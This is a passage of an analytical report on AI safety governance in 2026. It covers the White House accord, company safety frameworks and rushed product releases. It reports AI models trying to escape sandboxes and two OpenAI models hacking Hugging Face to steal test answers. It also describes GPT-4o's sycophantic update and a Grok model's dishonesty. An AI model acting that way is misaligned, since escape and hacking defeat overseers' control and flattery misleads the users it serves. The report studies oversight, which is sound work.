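The mention of hacking followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

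If a model tries to break out of its sandbox during training, the monitoring software in the first step should flag the attempt. The internal team should confirm that the software was running and that engineers have closed the gap, the auditor should test the same thing independently, and the directors should hear about it from all of them. This arrangement is good at catching controls that someone forgot to switch on.

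The audit is much less useful for judging whether the control was strict enough. The accord has the auditor assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If the company designed its monitoring to cover half of its training runs, an auditor could find that it covered exactly half and report no fault. The four steps also set no limit on escape attempts and no point at which a company must stop training a model.

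Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). It's hard to see how they would, because under the four steps each company's reports go to its own directors. Google would have no more access to the audit of OpenAI's controls than the public.

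### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable when the companies signed it. On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The task force started work later that month with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

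On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
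| Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt "minimum internal standards" for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates are an improvement, because an outsider can at least ask on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But each company writes its own "minimum internal standards" (the fourth row), so six companies could meet the deadline with six different minimums. One might require monitoring of every training run, and another might require it only for the largest models. Both would comply, and their auditors might check each company only against its own rule.

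The timetable also sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work. A company could hire one on 31 December and receive the first report after it had released two more models. The board meeting is only an aim. Companies will hire their auditors a month before the internal standards are due. The auditors could help improve the drafts, but doing so would make them less independent when they later check compliance.

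In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. So the deadlines are binding only in the sense in which Trump used the word in September.

### How the two rounds compare

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 16 companies, including Microsoft and Amazon | Six companies, without Microsoft or Amazon |
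| Precision | Eight promises on subjects from watermarks to cancer research, with no dates | Four steps on control and audit, with dates added in December |
| Checking | No arrangement for monitoring the promises | An internal team, an auditor hired by the company and a board committee, with a government task force overseeing the accord |
| Consequences | No penalties | No known penalties |

The accord provides a much better way to check whether companies keep their promises. In 2023 nobody was responsible for checking, and university researchers had to search company websites for evidence. Each company has now agreed to assign the job to named groups inside and outside the firm.

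The 2026 accord makes clear who should check, but "robust internal controls" is as vague as anything in the 2023 text. Some of the 2023 promises were easier to verify. For example, anyone can find out whether a company pays rewards for reported flaws, because the company has to publicize the scheme to attract reports.

The accord also calls for less openness than the 2023 commitments. Public reporting had more indicators than any other part of those commitments, while none of the four steps in the accord obliges a company to publish its findings. Of the five December deadlines, only the roadmap comes with a promise to announce anything. If researchers used public documents to score each deadline as a yes-or-no indicator, a company that hired an auditor, wrote its standards and held its board meeting in private would get one point out of five.

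The 2026 accord also drops most of the ethical content. The 2023 commitments covered bias, privacy and the protection of children in general terms. The accord's four steps mention none of these, though companies could add them because the list of dangers is not exhaustive. A company could complete all four steps without testing whether its chatbot treats people fairly. On this evidence, "afterthought" describes ethics better than safety.

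### The case for the accord

The accord's clearest advantage is speed. The companies signed it about a week after the dinner where the idea arose, and the first deadlines fall three months after the signing. The EU's harmonised standards, by contrast, are still unfinished after more than three years. If an auditor finds a broken control in February 2027, that will be well before a new federal law could have required anyone to check for one.

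A voluntary agreement is also easier to change, which is useful while the methods for testing frontier models are still unsettled. Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and use a single approach across several countries. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord aims to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

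Supporters also argue that the accord is a beginning. Its text says it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei called it "a start". This argument has some merit. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator for advanced AI and give the government power to block dangerous models. Two of them would rely on independent organisations to verify companies' safety work. Auditors who spend 2027 examining frontier developers would be better prepared for that role, and legislators would know more about what an audit can reveal.

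The accord also asks the companies to spend money on checks that federal law doesn't require. That is evidence against the charge that safety comes last, though probably weak evidence. An audit costs little for companies whose industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure. Some of them were also already taking some of these steps, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

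### The case against it

The accord has no means of enforcement, which matters most when keeping a promise would hurt a company's business. Suppose an auditor tells a company in March 2027 that its monitoring misses a fifth of its training runs. The repair will take six weeks, and a rival plans to launch a competing model in two. Under the accord, the company should fix the problem, but it could launch first and repair the monitoring later without paying a fine. Since the auditor reports to the board, customers might never learn about the choice.

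Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, questions putting "so much faith in self-policing" and points to the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. His reason is economic: developers make the unsafe decisions, and the American people bear the consequences. Better internal controls don't change that, because a company that finds a danger to outsiders must still pay to fix it.

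The law may give the accord a little more force than its text does. A company that promised an external audit and never arranged one would be harder to defend in a negligence case. The FTC can also act against firms that deceive consumers, and it has punished companies for breaking their own privacy promises. It is unclear whether the agency would treat broken promises under the accord the same way. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump did not name the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI.

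Another risk is that the accord will replace the law it is supposed to prepare for. Duball calls it a stopgap while Congress is deadlocked and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's description of the accord as a "start" with the reaction of David Sacks, a Trump adviser, who treated the signing as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The record so far supports the concern. The companies meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation replaced them, but more than three years later Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI safety.

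As a way for companies to find their own mistakes, the accord is sensible and better than what the White House obtained in 2023. It falls well short as a safety standard because the companies write the requirements and can ignore the results. Publishing the companies' minimum standards would narrow that gap considerably. If all six did so in January, outsiders could compare the standards, embarrass the company with the weakest and begin to assemble a common text. Several developers are separately planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could take on that work.

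### The Dumfries House Principles

Britain obtained its own pledge in early December 2026. King Charles III had invited AI companies and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and after two months of negotiation several developers agreed to ten principles drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit concerned with relations between Britain and the United States. The reported signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, as well as Microsoft, which had not signed the White House accord. Under the Dumfries House Principles, developers should build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep humans in control of them. The principles also cover fairness, human dignity and the environment, which restores some of the ethical content that the accord leaves out. They are less useful as a standard, because "honest by design" is even harder for an auditor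 to test than "robust internal controls", and LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have now signed the 2023 commitments, the accord and the Dumfries House Principles. The three documents contain 22 undertakings in total, and there is no known penalty for breaking any of them.

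## Company safety frameworks and how they were rewritten

The White House pledges left each company to decide how much danger is too much. Companies record those decisions in their safety frameworks, which are far more detailed than the pledges and originally included promises to stop work on a model that was too dangerous. But companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both changed theirs in ways that could let them take fewer precautions if a rival is careless.

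### How a framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2023) based it loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, under which laboratories take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. The method has four steps:

1. **Name a danger:** The company describes how a model could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.
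2. **Set a threshold:** It decides what ability would make the danger serious. In Anthropic's case, this was a model that substantially raised the risk of a catastrophic attack compared with search engines and textbooks.
3. **Test the model:** Staff and outside experts try to find out whether the model has that ability.
4. **Apply the safeguard or stop:** If the model reaches the threshold and the safeguards are ready, the company switches them on and continues. If they aren't ready, it pauses.

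The testing is difficult because a model may cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin for this. It tracked a model's "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Staff would test a model each time this measure had grown fourfold, and would design the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the level at which the real danger began. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. A model tested at 99 units would pass, and its next test would come at 396 units, past the warning level but still short of the danger.

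After a warning, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too strict, staff could write a better one and resume training. If the model really was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If it had already crossed the threshold, staff would lock away the weights immediately and senior managers would consider deleting them.

### From one framework to twelve

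The idea came from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models and was then called ARC Evals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic. In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

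METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. It looks for nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the use of a model | 12 | None |
| Oversight of the framework | 12 | None |
| A plan for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
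| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| A schedule for tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests designed to reveal a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

All twelve companies planned for changes to their frameworks, but only eight set conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether each framework contained an element, not how strict it was, so the count makes the frameworks look more alike than they are.

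The thresholds differ even for the same danger. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's 2025 policy used online resources from 2023 as the baseline. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a new model gave novices meaningful help that rival models already provided, it would cross OpenAI's threshold, but Meta could argue that it enabled nothing unique. The frameworks also cover different dangers. Google DeepMind's includes harmful manipulation and models that act against their operators' intentions, while Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

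Differences in timing can be just as important. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its "High" threshold, and during development for one at "Critical". Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities", a phrase open to dispute. Writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher describes one such dispute in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In February 2026 Google released an update to its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that its further tests had confirmed the system was safe to launch. A week later it released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the update had been running on that model all along.

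Senior executives make the final safety decisions at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" normally decide whether a model is safe enough, then inform the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves final decisions to the company's leadership. These executives know the models well, but they also run the businesses that would lose money from a pause.

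### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from 2023, called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. The promise weakened in stages:

| Version | If the safeguards are not ready | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No change, except in an extreme emergency such as a reckless project by a rogue state |
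| 2.2, May 2025 | Use equally strong temporary measures. If that fails, withdraw the model or delete its weights, and pause training of equally capable ones | Might lower the required safeguards if Anthropic would add little to the overall risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to delay only in two situations, both defined by what rivals are doing | Carry out the company's own plans, with no promise to meet its recommendations for the industry |

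In a footnote to its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic said that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would not count rivals' models when judging the risk from its own. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". By May 2025 Anthropic had added a different footnote, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The February 2026 version extended this exception.

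Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In that case, Anthropic will wait until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

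Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all about to finish models that could automate AI research, and xAI had weak safeguards, Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would not be clearly ahead and not all of its competitors would be safe. Yet this is the situation that worries Anthropic, which called it "likely enough" to prepare for.

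### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models had arrived before longer laboratory studies finished. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had moved slowly. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

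The underlying argument was that if a careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred a flexible policy to being tied "to the mast".

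Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, added a stronger reason for the change. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Anthropic's own staff had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a finding that it had could have cost the company a fortune. Removing the automatic pause makes it easier for them to report such a finding. But Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure, and kept its promise, by letting outsiders decide.

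The new version does add some useful duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the models' benefits justify those dangers. It must seek outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as firm commitments.

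Critics reply that Anthropic gave up the one promise that would have required a real sacrifice. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not pay for frontier models and then accept a long pause. OpenAI or Google could also use the competition argument and say that the world is safer with its own researchers at the frontier. If every company believes this about itself, none of them will pause.

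Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic responded to a California law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy stayed voluntary, so Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without changing the document that the law enforces. Gallagher expects other companies to do the same.

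Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances (Anthropic, 2026). The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases that its promises do not cover. This commits Anthropic to considering a pause, but outsiders can hardly check whether it has done so.

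### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made a similar exception ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Under its original Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, OpenAI scored each danger as low, medium, high or critical. The framework, as quoted by METR in March 2025, let the company release only models that scored "medium" or below once safeguards were in place, and keep developing only those that scored "high" or below.

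The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, kept only the two upper risk levels, High and Critical. A model at High now needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development too. This may not change much in practice, since the old rules also took safeguards into account. The revision also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that OpenAI tracks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the LessWrong forum, objects more to the loss of a category for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI now adds a danger to the framework once someone has identified it, which may be too late.

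The most disputed addition concerned competitors. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

- It must first confirm that the risks really have changed.
- It must admit publicly that it is making an adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
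- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

The public admission is valuable because it would stop OpenAI from lowering its safeguards in secret. The last two conditions are much weaker, because they are easiest to meet when the rival has been most reckless. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of requests for help with serious cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks none. OpenAI could then block only 50% and still be more protective than the rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely risen, since criminals could already use the rival's model.

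The clause lets the least careful frontier developer influence everyone else's safeguards. A universal standard would instead give every company a minimum that did not fall when one of them ignored it. Anthropic's 2026 policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

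A framework can also fail without anyone rewriting it, if the company interprets the rules in its own favour. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that under the Preparedness Framework this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in case the model deceived its developers or worked against their intentions. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

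OpenAI answered that its wording was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work alone for long periods). It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz both read the framework and found it unambiguous.

OpenAI's answer has a weakness even if it read the framework correctly. According to Gallagher, the company said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. If so, the model's failure to show this ability was poor evidence that it lacked it. A cautious rule would have required the safeguards until a good test could rule the ability out. Anthropic's 2025 policy had such a rule. The company would treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was below it.

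xAI provides a cruder example. In August 2025 it set a limit on dishonesty, promising not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. This was a precise numerical threshold of the kind many critics of frameworks want, but it had no effect because xAI also decided which models it covered.

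### Did a model cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold?

A more serious dispute began in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified suitable safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, reports that several experts thought the models had reached that level.

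A model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended real systems, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out an entirely new strategy for attacking a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the rule covered the incident. The models had worked on their own over a weekend, tried different lines of attack and combined several unknown flaws. But he said "all severity levels" might include flaws that give an attacker deep control of an operating system, and it was unclear whether the models had used any that serious. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, asked whether OpenAI disputed the Critical label. OpenAI did not answer, but said it was reviewing the incident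 with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

The critics' case is stronger on the second route, which does not mention severity levels. The models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, apparently without being told to. Whether they crossed the threshold then depends on whether their strategy was new and the target well defended. Outsiders could not settle this from the press reports. OpenAI reasonably wanted a full investigation before answering. But a rule meant to halt dangerous work should also specify what happens during the investigation, and an outside body should be able to decide whether the threshold was crossed.

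The incident also weakened the defence OpenAI gave in February. The models reportedly acted on their own for days. That looks very much like long-range autonomy, so Johnson asked where the missing safeguards were now.

### How seven experts graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the broadest comparison of company safety practices. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, so it has an interest in showing that voluntary measures fall short. It collected the evidence, and the grades came from seven outside experts: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Most are academics, but Revanur leads Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in July.

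The panel considered 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and safety frameworks. The evidence came mainly from public documents, test results and press reports up to 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face breach. Five of the nine companies also answered a survey. Experts graded only the areas they knew, chose how much weight to give each indicator, and could explain their grades in writing. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

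| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The three failing companies are xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. xAI had published a framework, but the index found no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions and no evidence of a meaningful safety team. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework. Mistral ranked last despite having signed the Seoul commitments, so signing them guaranteed little. Publishing a framework was not enough to pass either, and Z.ai and Alibaba, which had none, scored slightly higher overall than xAI.

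The institute's views affect what it measures. Companies can gain credit for supporting safety laws and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company that built safe models but opposed both would lose marks. However, both indicators fall under information sharing, and leaving that whole area out of the average would not change the order of the top four companies or the bottom three.

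The institute acknowledges that the grades, like the scores for the 2023 pledges, depend largely on what companies disclose. This matters least for the published frameworks, in which the index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Even so, the panel gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade because the rest of it was the most detailed.

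### Weak commitment or learning?

Companies should revise their frameworks, because the first versions contained much guesswork. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that, under its original policy, it had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design one set of tests around the sixfold safety margin. It then replaced the margin with a more general requirement, because the science could not support such a precise figure, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff could do them properly. These changes made the policy easier to obey, but they look like learning, because the reasons were specific and Anthropic published the mistakes behind them.

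The timing of a revision can help show whether a company loosened a rule because it learned something or because it wanted to avoid an expense. If it learned something, the change should follow new evidence, whereas a change made to avoid an expense will tend to come just before the rule applies. In May 2025, the same month it put its stricter safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to protect against employees with regular access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of outsiders misusing a model, and that the few employees able to steal one hardly changed the risk. Anthropic may be right, but it reached this view when the old standard was about to become expensive to meet.

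The February 2026 rewrite is harder to judge by its timing. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic reported that it was becoming difficult to rule out that its newest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. This was evidence that the tests were failing and also a sign that stricter rules might soon apply, so the rewrite could have been a response to either.

Anthropic has improved parts of its framework by adding thresholds and more reporting, and by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy, the power to request external reviews. But the major revisions have reduced what the company must do when safety conflicts with keeping up with rivals, and OpenAI's 2025 clause moved in the same direction. If the companies were only responding to what they had learned, some of the evidence should have led them to adopt stricter duties here too, especially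 as their models became more dangerous.

The best evidence would be a company accepting a loss because of its framework. After its February 2026 rewrite dropped the duty to pause, Anthropic still restricted Mythos in April and delayed training its next model in November. Those decisions were voluntary, though, and Anthropic may not repeat them, so other companies cannot plan around them. On balance, Anthropic probably changed its tests because of what it had learned and dropped its promise to pause mainly because of competition, even if it was candid about why.

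Companies could make the difference easier to see. They could apply a looser rule only to models whose training starts after the change, so that nobody could rewrite a rule to clear a model already in training. They could also publish, before testing, which results would count as crossing a threshold, and let an external auditor decide unclear cases. Anthropic's July policy takes a small step in this direction by requiring the board and the Trust to approve the Risk Report when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If either refused, it would be the first clear sign that someone other than the company's executives can enforce the framework.

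## Products released before their safeguards: GPT-4o and Grok

Even a well-written safety framework depends on the people who decide whether a product is ready. Press reports, lawsuits and an unusually frank company post describe how OpenAI and xAI made several of these decisions. OpenAI's staff objected to a rushed launch in 2024 and had doubts about an update in 2025, but the company released both. Safety staff at X, the social network linked to xAI, warned that people could misuse Grok's image tools, but xAI then gave the tools to everyone with an account.

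### One week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, three people said safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, despite complaints. The staff expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the tests seemed to matter so little.

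OpenAI denied the charge. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features for more safety work. A member of the preparedness team said a week was enough for the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April the same team member had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version the team had already tested if the tests found anything alarming.

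The fallback plan is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result could have changed the product. But the plan did not change the launch date, and it worked only if the testers could recognise a problem within a week. If a biology test had given an unclear result on the fifth day, and a proper repeat would have taken three weeks, the team would have had to treat the result as either a pass or an alarm, with the launch party already planned. OpenAI had also warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to review the results.

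The GPT-4o case is about how OpenAI made its decision rather than about harm, because nobody has shown that the model was capable of causing a catastrophe. The preparedness team member said their reaction afterwards was, "Let's not do it again." The company promised to allow more time in future.

Testing periods had apparently shortened by April 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 but gave testers only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Sources blamed competition with Google, Meta and xAI. When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

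Shorter testing isn't always worse. An experienced team can automate work that once took weeks, and the six months of testing for GPT-4 may have included a good deal of learning. But some tests still need time, such as a trial of whether novices do better in a laboratory with a model's help. If a model is ready to launch in days, the company will not delay it for that trial unless someone has the authority to require it.

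### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

During part of a model's training, several reward signals score its answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

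The company then reviewed the update in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | The results generally looked good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small group of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
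| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |

The testers did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. But the company had no test for sycophancy, and its research on related issues such as emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process.

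The company considered holding back the update because of the testers' doubts alone, but launched it because the trial users had responded well. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The post doesn't name the person who made the decision.

### Why the numbers won

The trial could not have settled the testers' doubts, because sycophancy tends to improve the figures OpenAI used to judge the model. In a hypothetical test, 10,000 people ask whether to leave their jobs and open a restaurant. Each sees one answer that calls the plan brilliant and another that points out how little money they have saved. If 5,500 prefer the first answer, the flattering model wins by ten percentage points, and a still more flattering model might win by more. A manager looking at the result would see only that users preferred the update.

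OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and as one of the measures in the trial. Because the model had been trained partly to earn these ratings, high ratings in the trial did not by themselves show that it was a good model.

The testers' warning was also hard to use. They could not say how many users the update would harm, or how badly, and people deciding on a launch can compare two percentages more easily than a percentage and a tester's impression. The downside of a delay was also easier to see than the harm of a release. If the testers had been wrong, OpenAI would have held back a popular update for nothing, whereas most of the harm from a flattering chatbot would happen later, in private conversations.

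OpenAI could have treated the experts' unease as a reason to run another test, even though there was a reasonable case for trusting the figures. A few experts can be wrong, and people who designed a model's personality may dislike any change to it. OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it could hardly have stopped each one whenever somebody felt uneasy. But a test using a few dozen questions from users with bad plans, with the answers marked by people who knew what good advice looked like, might have revealed the problem within days.

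OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, within about five days of starting the release. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about another day. Five days was still long enough to reach a very large number of people, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If half of them used the new version, and it led one in 10,000 of those to make a bad decision, that would be 25,000 people.

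OpenAI then changed its approval process. It said problems such as deception, unreliability and personality could now block a launch, even when user trials looked good and the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, run an early trial for volunteers in some cases, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. These changes address the actual mistake, which suggests that the company had learned from it. But OpenAI still decides how serious a tester's doubt must be to block a launch, and no outsider can check whether such a doubt has ever done so.

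### What xAI knew before it released Grok's image editor

xAI's chatbot Grok has a public account on X. In December 2025 xAI built its image-editing tools into the network. Anyone with an account could then tag Grok under a stranger's photograph, ask it to change the picture and have the result posted in public. Within days, people were using it to undress women and children.

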